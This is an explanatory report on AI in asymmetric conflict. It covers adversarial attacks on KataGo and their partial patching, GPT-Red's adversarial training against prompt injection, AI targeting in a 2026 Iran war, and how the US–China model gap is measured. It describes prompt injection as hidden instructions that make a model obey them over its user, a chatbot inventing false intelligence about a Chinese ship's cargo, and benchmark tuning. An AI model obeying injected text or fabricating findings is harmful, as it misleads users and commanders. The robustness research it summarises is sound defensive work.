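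A human sentry would have spotted any of the Marines. The detector had learned what a walking Marine looks like, which was enough for every case in its training data. This is one anecdote about an early system, and the engineers could have trained it to detect somersaults in an afternoon by filming some, but they would still have had to think of the box and the tree. The Marines needed only a few minutes and no knowledge of how the software worked.

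### Patching the weakness

KataGo's developer began to fix the ring problem in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after the researchers trained it further against the repaired program, it began to win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on later versions. They also tried a more thorough defence, training KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. The table gives the results for attackers trained against each version.

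| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made attackers win less often, and Wang and colleagues found that each extra win against a repaired KataGo took more computing than before. They thought that enough defensive training might eventually make attacks require too much computing to be practical. But after nine rounds, a superhuman program still lost four games in ten to an opponent that had used about a quarter as much computing.

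Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not been part of the nine rounds. It found its own version of the ring and won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% as much computing as KataGo. To a human, the different rings look almost the same and are equally easy to deal with, but KataGo seems to have learned each one separately. Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

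*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern in a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network against an attacker cut successful attacks at its weakest point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of the successful attacks after that. The network's accuracy at its normal job also fell, from about 96% to 94.5%.

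*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives a possible reason why neural networks are vulnerable to attack. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker may be able to disturb one by changing another. Small experimental models with more overlap were easier to attack, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. The evidence is limited to these small models, so it is far from certain that large models behave the same way. If they do, making one more robust could mean that it represents fewer features, which would explain why robustness tends to reduce ordinary performance.

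*GPT-Red* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, which is for language models. Its developers trained an attacking model at the same time as a varied set of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks such as prompt injection, slipping instructions into the text a model reads so that it obeys them instead of its user. The defenders earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original task. Their resistance rose almost steadily, including on tests they had not trained on, and defenders that faced a trained attacker improved fastest. This is a better result than KataGo's, perhaps because the defenders were more varied. A harder test, which KataGo failed, would be to train a new attacker against the finished defender and continue until the attacker wins.

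### When the stronger side adapts

Most of these tricks lose their value once the stronger side understands them. It can encrypt its video, change its flight routes or train its detection system on footage of somersaults, and it usually has more engineers for this work. When Russian jamming made American satellite-guided bombs miss in Ukraine in 2023, the manufacturer modified them and they became more accurate again, according to The Washington Post. A weaker side that finds a flaw also has to decide when to exploit it, because doing so reveals the flaw to the stronger side.

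The repair may take a long time, though. Wired reported in 2012 that only 30 to 50% of Predators and their successors, the Reapers, fully encrypted their transmissions, four years after the discovery of the Iraqi recordings. Such a delay is embarrassing in peacetime, but a war may end before the repair is finished. The campaign over Kosovo lasted eleven weeks, and a weaker side that can avoid defeat for that long may not need its decoys to work afterward.

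Ukraine's use of drones is the best recent example of a shrinking advantage. Ukrainian units adapted cheap racing drones to carry explosives and used them widely in 2023, partly to make up for a shortage of shells. Russia copied them, built them in large numbers and put jammers on its vehicles. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025, Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated that 60 to 80% of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets. They also found that small drones of all kinds caused 60 to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment, so drones remained Ukraine's most important weapon even though most of them failed. Weapons that lose their early advantage can still be useful, but an army needs many more of them to get the same result.

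Russia took the next step in 2024, when its forces began to use drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, so they have no radio link to jam. In early 2025 Russia used them against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region, which contributed to Ukraine's retreat from most of the area that March. Ukraine was soon building fibre-optic drones too, and both armies hung nets over their supply roads. It's now hard to say which side is the weaker one adapting to the other's technology. Russia has the larger army and economy, but Ukraine led in small drones before Russia took the lead in countering jamming.

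Both sides are also putting AI on drones so they can continue towards their targets after jamming cuts off the pilot. This takes much less computing than a frontier model. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) report that Ukraine is using models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Nvidia boards with about a fourteenth of the power of the company's H200 data-centre chip. Russia can get such boards too. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found one in a Russian V2U attack drone.

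A drone that steers by sight is harder to jam, but it has to recognise its target, so its designers have to guess what that target will look like. Soldiers on both sides already weld cages and metal sheets to their tanks, hiding the shape of some of them. They do this mainly to stop the explosion, but it probably also makes the tanks harder to recognise for a small model trained on photographs.

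## What did the 2026 Iran war show about AI-enabled superiority?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The Americans had far better aircraft, missiles and satellites than the Iranians. They also had Claude, a frontier AI model made by Anthropic, to help them sort intelligence and choose targets. The Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, reported that this was Claude's first use in a major war. Nine months later the United States had still not won. On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) wrote in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

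### American aims and expectations

The United States kept changing its justifications for the war, so it is hard to say exactly what it wanted. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* traces the war to an American vow that Iran would never have nuclear weapons. Talks between the two countries had collapsed shortly before the attack. Some officials probably also hoped to bring down the Iranian government. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. A diplomat from a country outside the war thought Washington had overestimated the chances of regime change, according to *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, where Marcus paraphrases the diplomat from memory.

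Zeteo's *Why Trump's Iran War Was 'Doomed From the Very Start'* quotes an anonymous senior official as saying that the United States went in with "no real mission". This is weak evidence of what planners believed in February, because it comes from one official who spoke after the war had gone badly, to an outlet fiercely opposed to Trump.

Whether the war succeeded depends on which aim an analyst uses to judge it. In *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Boot writes that the bombing degraded Iran's armed forces but did not topple the government or secure nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium.

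American expectations of AI are better documented. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy that would give the best American models to the Pentagon's three million staff. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and he had good evidence for the claim about speed.

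### What the Maven Smart System does

The main AI system in the war was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it works. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents, and puts it on one map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. The software then uses distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

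Claude let analysts ask questions in ordinary language. A former technical chief of the programme said language models could also find patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had sped up targeting tenfold, and language models a further fivefold.

US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide a more concrete measurement. A targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the team of more than 2,000 that had done the same job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, the exercises had no real enemy trying to hide.

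Much of the gain seems to come from putting the data in one place rather than from better models. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Another official said Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems. A rival with a weaker language model could probably get much of the same benefit by connecting its databases.

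The United States took a long time to absorb the technology. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. By May 2025 the system had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Pentagon also depended on a single supplier, Anthropic, for its language model, and the two quarrelled just as the war approached. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, conceded that he could not easily switch to other models on classified networks.

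### Thirteen thousand targets

With Maven's help, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. Planners had drawn up and approved the target list before the war, so that number measures how fast the forces struck targets rather than how fast they found them. Some of the intelligence behind the list was years old.

The pace also dropped quickly. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports just over 2,000 American targets in the first six days, so the average after the opening day was about 200 a day. By the end of the first month the total had reached 13,000, or roughly 430 a day. That figure includes Israel's strikes, however, so it can't all be attributed to Maven. The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft are ready and how many missiles are left.

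In July Cooper told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. But Iran kept firing, so many of the weapons it was using must have been missing from the list. The US Air Force had a similar problem on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, where its sensors worked well but covered only the roads on its maps.

### Iran's response

Iran fought back despite losing Supreme Leader Khamenei, whose son succeeded him, and several senior commanders. On 1 March, the day after the war began, it launched 867 drones and 339 missiles, mostly at the Gulf Arab states that host American forces. Kateryna Bondar compiled these figures from official statements and open sources in CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Over the next week, Iran launched 190 to 392 drones and missiles a day.

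Most of the drones were Shaheds, which fly up to 1,500 miles and explode on their target. They are small, easy to hide and quick to launch, so American pilots had little chance of hitting them on the ground. Iran varied its mix of weapons by target. Drones made up about 85% of the attacks on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where Iran was trying to wear down their defences and disrupt their economies. In Qatar, which has a large American air base, missiles made up 68% of the attacks.

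Iran's attacks damaged or destroyed American aircraft on the ground and several of the radars that the defenders used to spot incoming weapons. They also reportedly hit parts of the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. In Kuwait, air-defence crews mistook three American F-15E fighters for enemies and shot them down. CSIS attributes this to the difficulty of tracking friendly aircraft in a sky full of drones.

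Bondar thinks Iran planned the drop in launches after the first day, with one large wave to overwhelm the defences and then a steadier rate that it could sustain. American and Israeli bombing may instead have caused the drop by destroying launchers and killing crews, which would be a success for the targeting. The daily totals fit either explanation, and both are probably partly true. But the bombing did not bring the launch rate close to zero that week.

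Iran had help with its drones. A drone wreck in the Emirates had markings from a Russian factory and a Russian navigation unit that resists jamming. Russia got the original Shahed design from Iran after 2022, so it may have improved the drone in Ukraine and then sent some back to Iran. Iran used AI too, mainly to fake images and videos.

Iran's most damaging move was to close the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global energy crisis. About a fifth of the world's oil used to pass through the strait, which is less than 40 km wide at its narrowest. Iran can keep it closed without beating the US Navy, by hitting enough ships that owners and insurers will not risk sending more. A cheap drone is enough to hit a ship. Trade will not recover until the US Navy can make the route safe almost every day.

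### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attack cost. Boot gives the price of a common Shahed as about $35,000 and that of a Patriot, the main American air-defence missile, as $3.4 million. If one Patriot stops one drone, then:

cost-exchange ratio = $3,400,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 97

The defender spends $97 for every dollar the attacker spends. The table compares the Patriot with THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, and with the small interceptor drones that Ukraine uses, with prices from CSIS.

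| Interceptor | Price per shot | Cost-exchange ratio against a Shahed, if one shot is enough |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD | $12.7 million | 363 |
| Patriot | $3.4 million | 97 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–4,000 | 0.06–0.11 |

Cheap interceptor drones shift the advantage to the defender, even though they miss more often. Ukrainian officials claim a success rate of over 60%, and at 60% a defender needs an average of 1.67 drones per kill. That raises the cost per kill to between about $3,300 and $6,700, and the cost ratio to between 0.1 and 0.2.

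The poor ratio came from the choice of weapon, and a better one was already available. Ukraine says it made more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and it had been shooting down Russian Shaheds for years. Yet the United States had no low-cost drone defence in the field when it attacked Iran, which builds Shaheds, and the Gulf states turned to Ukraine for help only after the war had begun. American planners could have anticipated the Shaheds, which newspapers had already covered.

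Interceptor drones cannot stop ballistic missiles, however, and they need trained crews, sensors to find targets, and software to assign an interceptor to each target. Boot credits Ukrainian technology with shooting down more than 90% of Russia's Shaheds, but that figure presumably reflects all of Ukraine's defences, including guns and jamming. Western companies are developing their own interceptors at tens of thousands of dollars each, so each would cost about as much as the drone it shoots down.

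The comparison between a Patriot and a Shahed may also apply to only a minority of the Patriots fired. The United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 in the first 16 days. Bondar's percentages imply that Iran launched about 880 missiles in the first eight days of March alone. Crews often fire two interceptors at a ballistic missile, so those missiles could account for 1,760 Patriots. The true number is lower because some were slower cruise missiles and other systems stopped some, but Iran also launched more missiles in the second week. If a missile cost, say, $1 million, firing two Patriots at it would give a cost ratio of about seven, which is still unfavourable but far lower than the 97 for a Patriot against a Shahed.

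### The value of what the interceptor protects

A defender who thinks only about the ratio would let a $35,000 drone hit a refinery. The better comparison is between the price of the interceptor and the damage that it prevents. A Patriot that is sure to hit is worth firing when:

chance that the drone will hit × damage if it does > price of the Patriot

If the drone has an even chance of hitting its target, the Patriot is worth firing at the drone when a hit would cause more than $6.8 million in damage. An air-defence radar, a parked fighter or a crowded building is worth much more than that, but an empty warehouse isn't.

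The United States could also afford the total. At $3.4 million each, 1,700 Patriots cost about $5.8 billion, well under 1% of annual US defence spending. Iran's drones in the first week cost it around $75 million, but its economy is far smaller. If both sides could have kept buying weapons at these prices, the richer one might have accepted a bad cost ratio for years.

### Interceptor stocks

The defenders fired about 106 Patriots a day, faster than anyone can buy them. A factory would have to make nearly 39,000 a year to keep up. If production were 1,000 a year, a round number used for illustration, replacing the Patriots fired in the first 16 days would take 20 months.

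Scarcity makes each remaining Patriot interceptor worth more than its price. A crew with 500 in reserve can fire one at a drone without running short, but a crew with five may need that interceptor tomorrow to stop a ballistic missile, which nothing else can do. Iran's drones therefore weakened the defense even when they were all shot down, because every expensive missile fired at a drone was unavailable for a more dangerous target.

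The United States also ran down its offensive weapons. It fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and the Army's entire stock of a new ballistic missile, the Precision Strike Missile. Boot expects rebuilding the stockpiles of such weapons to take years, and he cites experts who think the United States could run out of key munitions within the first week of a war with China.

He contrasts this with cheap drones. The whole American military fielded 16,000 drones in 2026, while Ukraine, a much smaller and poorer country, planned to build seven million. Many of Ukraine's are tiny and last for one flight, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in fighting power. But it suggests that the United States had spent its money on making each weapon as capable as possible, and had much less to spare for a long war.

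Maven may have worsened the shortage of offensive missiles. A force that can pick targets ten times as fast will use up its missiles ten times as fast if commanders strike everything on the list. Slow target selection used to limit how quickly missiles were fired. Once software removed that limit, the number of strikes was limited by the supply of missiles instead.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gives an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites the Iranian authorities' figure of 175 dead, including 168 schoolgirls.

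The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but Bloomberg interviewed people familiar with it, and The New Indian Express summarises the findings. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the elite wing of Iran's military. Satellite images showed that over the years it had gained a wall separating it from the base, its own entrances and a playground. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and left a note in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the military's target database. Others later reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

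When the negotiations with Iran collapsed, the planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Over five days, that would be one target every seven minutes, day and night. Intelligence officers, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the school in Minab, and they were confident throughout that it was a military site. The Pentagon had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on that team looked at Minab.

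Many reviewers missed the mistake because their checks were not independent. If five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing an error and investigate separately, only one error in 32 gets past all of them. Adding reviewers does almost nothing, however, when they all trust the same database entry. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* sensibly argues that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but the people in the chain at Minab saw no reason to question anything.

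Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and says it is not responsible for the data that the military puts into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence. But Bloomberg found that some military staff had expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir added tools for this after the strike. Both accounts can be true, since the software may have worked as its designers intended while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform.

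An outdated database can cause this kind of disaster without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had misidentified the building and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address. At Minab the error also began with a wrong record. AI's most likely contribution was to help make such a large opening attack possible, which left less time to examine each target. People decided to strike so soon and to shrink the civilian-harm team. With a slower system, the planners would probably have attacked fewer sites on the first day, and the school might not have been among them.

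Speed also multiplies the errors already in the files. If one target record in 1,000 were wrong in this way, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would hit 13 such places. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that checking the results afterwards matters most, because a military that doesn't check cannot tell if its tools are helping. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

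Accountability has been slow. The investigators submitted their report in April, and it was still under review in June. Trump at first blamed the Iranian military without giving evidence, and in June he said it might never be possible to establish fault. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials in Washington had concluded within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible.

### The report about a Chinese ship

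At Minab the software passed on a human mistake, but in another case that spring a chatbot seems to have created the error. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that the American military had circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Four people described the episode to CNN, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details of the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air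 when officials looked more closely and found that the claim had come from a chatbot. One source called the report "entirely false", and another said it "almost started a war".

The last phrase is one anonymous person's opinion, and China might well have responded to a boarding only by protesting. CNN could not determine which chatbot the analyst used, so the episode is not evidence against Maven or Claude. The Pentagon and the command that supplied the original intelligence did not comment.

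The second use of AI was probably as harmful as the first. An officer has less reason to doubt a chatbot's answer in the usual format of an intelligence report than in a chat window. The report looks like a trained analyst's work, and the officer cannot see that nobody checked it. American agencies have no common standard for verifying what these tools produce, and one of CNN's sources knew of similar fabrications elsewhere in the intelligence services.

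A human caught the error in time, which did not happen at Minab. But the military had adopted the tools to save time, and if an analyst has to confirm every item on a manifest by hand, the chatbot may save very little.

### How much of the result was due to AI?

Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat who studies technology and war, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said the targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but do not address whether more strikes will win the war. Arquilla (2026) goes further in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, writing that strategic air power failed again even with AI's help.

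Defenders of the bombing argue that it achieved a great deal. In a few weeks the attackers killed much of Iran's leadership and degraded its armed forces, with little risk to their own pilots. Defenders are describing the campaign's effect in battle and critics are describing its political result, so both descriptions are accurate. A Newsweek headline about AI "betraying" the war is therefore misleading, and the former officials in the article said the systems had largely done what their programmers intended.

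Without Maven, the Americans would have hit about 100 targets on the first day, if CSIS is right about the tenfold increase. More Iranian commanders might have survived, and Iran might have fired more missiles at the start. American munitions would have lasted longer. But Iran would still have had thousands of cheap drones and a coast on the Strait of Hormuz.

If Maven had been flawless, the school would not have been on the target list. But the Americans would still have lacked cheap interceptors and used missiles faster than factories could replace them, and aircraft alone still could not have removed the uranium. A flawless Maven would have helped most against the hidden drones. If it could have found every launcher and workshop, Iran could not have kept tankers out of the strait for so long. Better AI could matter a lot here, but finding hidden launchers and workshops is a much harder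 problem than sorting a list of known buildings.

Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, suggests that AI helped with operations but failed at strategy. He argues that these models understand the world poorly, cope badly with new situations and flatter their users. But the diplomat he paraphrases only presumed that the United States had used AI in its strategy, and there is no good public evidence that anyone asked a model whether to start the war. If no one did, bad advice from a model can't explain the decision to start it.

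The choice of aim probably explains the outcome in Iran better than the quality of the AI does. Earlier in 2026, American forces reportedly used Claude, through another Palantir system, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That operation had a narrow task with a clear end, and it succeeded. In Iran, American forces used the same model and the same company's software in a war whose aims were broad and kept changing. Two cases prove little, and Venezuela was also a much weaker opponent, but it would be odd to use AI to explain both the success and the failure.

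Assessments of the war have also changed over time. After one day the campaign looked like a triumph. In June, Perry (2026) wrote in *The Iran war ended terribly for the US* as though the war were over and only the Iranian regime had emerged strong. By November the two sides were fighting, the strait was effectively blockaded, and American support for the war was still falling. This resembles Mack's 1975 argument that a weaker side wins by outlasting its enemy's patience at home. Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in the midterm elections on 3 November.

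## How far apart are the United States and China in AI, and how is that measured?

Iran had no frontier model to compete with Claude, but China has several, and the best of them are probably six or seven months behind the best American ones. That estimate covers only released models and averages over tasks on which the gap varies a lot.

The measured gap can depend on the task, as with Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of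 Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the strongest American models could run any code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never could.

### Scores on the same test

Level gaps are the easiest figures to find because leaderboards publish new scores within days of a release. Arena, one of the most popular, shows people two anonymous answers to the same request, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a rating for each model. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June, and cost 40% less. Votes are a reasonable measure of what people like in everyday use, but a poor guide to performance on long or technical jobs, where most voters couldn't check the answer.

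The 2.7% gap that Caixin Global reported in April comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Earlier editions of the Index calculated the gap from Arena's ratings. If the 2026 edition did too, the percentage means very little, because these ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Suppose the leader has 1,500 points and the follower has 1,460. The gap is 2.7% of the leader's rating, and Arena's voters should prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, people would vote as before, but the gap would fall to 1.6%.

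*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in China Daily on 9 October, gives a more recent figure of "around 3 percent". The newspaper is state-run, but the number comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15% early in the year and 9% in May. The gap fell to 3% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. Bloomberg and Stanford must be measuring different things, because their combined figures would show China falling well behind between April and May and then catching up again by October.

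Rankings are even less stable. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 was third in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and ninth by mid-September. K3 fell because four American companies had released better models.

By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That is a gap of 28%, about seven weeks after the report of a 3% gap. However, Bloomberg may have used other tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its own. Chinese models do slightly worse on some of the added tests, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Running the older models on the new tests would show how much of the gap is new.

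### Looking back in time

Epoch AI measures time lags on its index by taking the best Chinese score as of each day and finding the last day on which the best American score was no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with an average of seven. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

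Newer scores, which Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, put K3 at 157.3 points. The American frontier passed that level on 5 March, when OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Pro raised it from 156.2 to 158.6, so K3 arrived 4.4 months behind. But with its margin of error, K3's score could be anywhere from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores are exact, the lag could be anything from 2.8 to 5.3 months.

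K3 also scored slightly above the best models that Google, Meta and xAI had released by then, although the margins of error overlap. The American lead on this index came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Pentagon would have had no measurable lead if it had been unable to buy from either company.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a rival scores 159 on Epoch's index on 3 September 2026, and a new American model raises the frontier to 167 the same day. The earlier steps in the table are Epoch's real figures.

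| Date in 2026 | Best American score |
|---|---|
| 5 March | 158.6 |
| 23 April | 161.7 |
| 9 June | 162.5 |
| 3 September | 167 |

The American frontier first passed 159 on 23 April. From then to 3 September is 133 days, so the rival is 4.4 months behind. An analyst could instead start from the level gap of 8 points and divide it by the frontier's average speed of 14 points a year:

(167 − 159) ÷ 14 = 0.57 years, or about 6.9 months

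Both calculations are correct, but they differ by two and a half months because the frontier advances in jumps, as described earlier. On 2 September, the day before the latest jump, the level gap was only 3.5 points, which converts to 3.0 months.

A line through the American scores smooths out the jumps. Epoch's line passed 159 on about 26 March and had reached 165.3 by 3 September, which gives a lag of 5.3 months. Two departures from the line explain nearly all of the two-and-a-half-month difference between the other two answers. The new model is 1.7 points above the line, which is about a month and a half of progress at the average speed. The actual frontier also passed 159 about four weeks after the line did, because nobody released a better model than GPT-5.4 Pro until late April.

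scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to define the lag: from the next American model above the rival's score, from the next one below it, or from fitted lines. The first underestimates the lag and the second overestimates it.

| Method | Counts from | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Next American model above 159 | 23 April | 4.4 |
| Fitted line | 26 March | 5.3 |
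| Next American model below 159 | 5 March | 6.0 |
| Points divided by average speed | – | 6.9 |

scaling01 prefers the fitted line, and for a general estimate this seems right, since the answer doesn't depend so much on which week a company chose for its launch. It does assume that progress is steady. Epoch fitted its line to models released up to June, so the September value is an extrapolation.

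### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro in April. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and controlled how much text each model could use on a task. Some of the tests were private, so no developer could have trained on them.

CAISI combines the results with a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. Every model gets an ability score and every question gets a difficulty score, and the two are related like this:

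chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A model succeeds half the time on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and each extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a question that V4 Pro gets right half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

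V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so CAISI put its lag at about eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag six months.

Deliberate bias seems unlikely, although CAISI belongs to the US government and a sceptic might expect it to favour American companies. CAISI checked that it was running V4 Pro properly by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one of the tests. Epoch also reached nearly the same match, giving V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5 150, although the two organisations probably share some public tests.

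Tests of this kind measure a model's best performance and leave out price. CAISI measured price separately and found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven tests. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An armed force that wants to run thousands of copies of a model might care more about price than about a lead of a few months in capability.

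### How a small gap can hide a long lag

CAISI's formula also explains why the gap between models' percentage scores shrinks as a test becomes easy for them. An example is a test with equally difficult questions, taken by two models that are 460 points apart, as V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were.

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.4% | 43.4 |
| 90% | 99.2% | 9.2 |
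| 98% | 99.9% | 1.9 |

The lag is about eight months in every row. Near a test's maximum score, the leader has almost no room to outscore the follower. A test that is far too hard also hides the gap, because both models score close to zero.

CAISI's real results follow the pattern. V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests, with an average gap of four points. On the other three, the average gap was 35 points. The six included a set of graduate-level science questions, on which the models scored 90% and 96%, and three sets of high-school math competition problems, on which both scored at least 96%. The other three tests covered hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. A journalist could honestly describe the two models as almost equal or far apart, depending on which tests the article mentioned.

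One of the mathematics tests reversed the order of the models. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 95.0%, a difference of less than two of the test's 58 problems. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

### Tuning to public tests

Developers choose which results to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it lagged by eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

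Choosing favourable tests could explain this on its own. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, and some of the answers may be in the training data by accident. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, look at first as if they reflect this kind of training. V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on PortBench, a private test, they scored 44% and 78%.

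The results of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, suggest a different explanation. It scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro. Either both companies tuned their models to the public test to about the same extent, or PortBench is harder and so separates models that score similarly on the public test. The second seems more likely. Private tests are still much better evidence than public ones, but a Chinese model's lower score on a private test does not prove that its developer cheated.

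Scores also depend on the prompt used in a test. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The wording of a prompt could therefore change the order of the leading models when they are two points apart.

### Hacking tests

AISI measured a hacking lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 tests of narrow skills, and that V4 Pro fell between two older American models, from August and November 2025.

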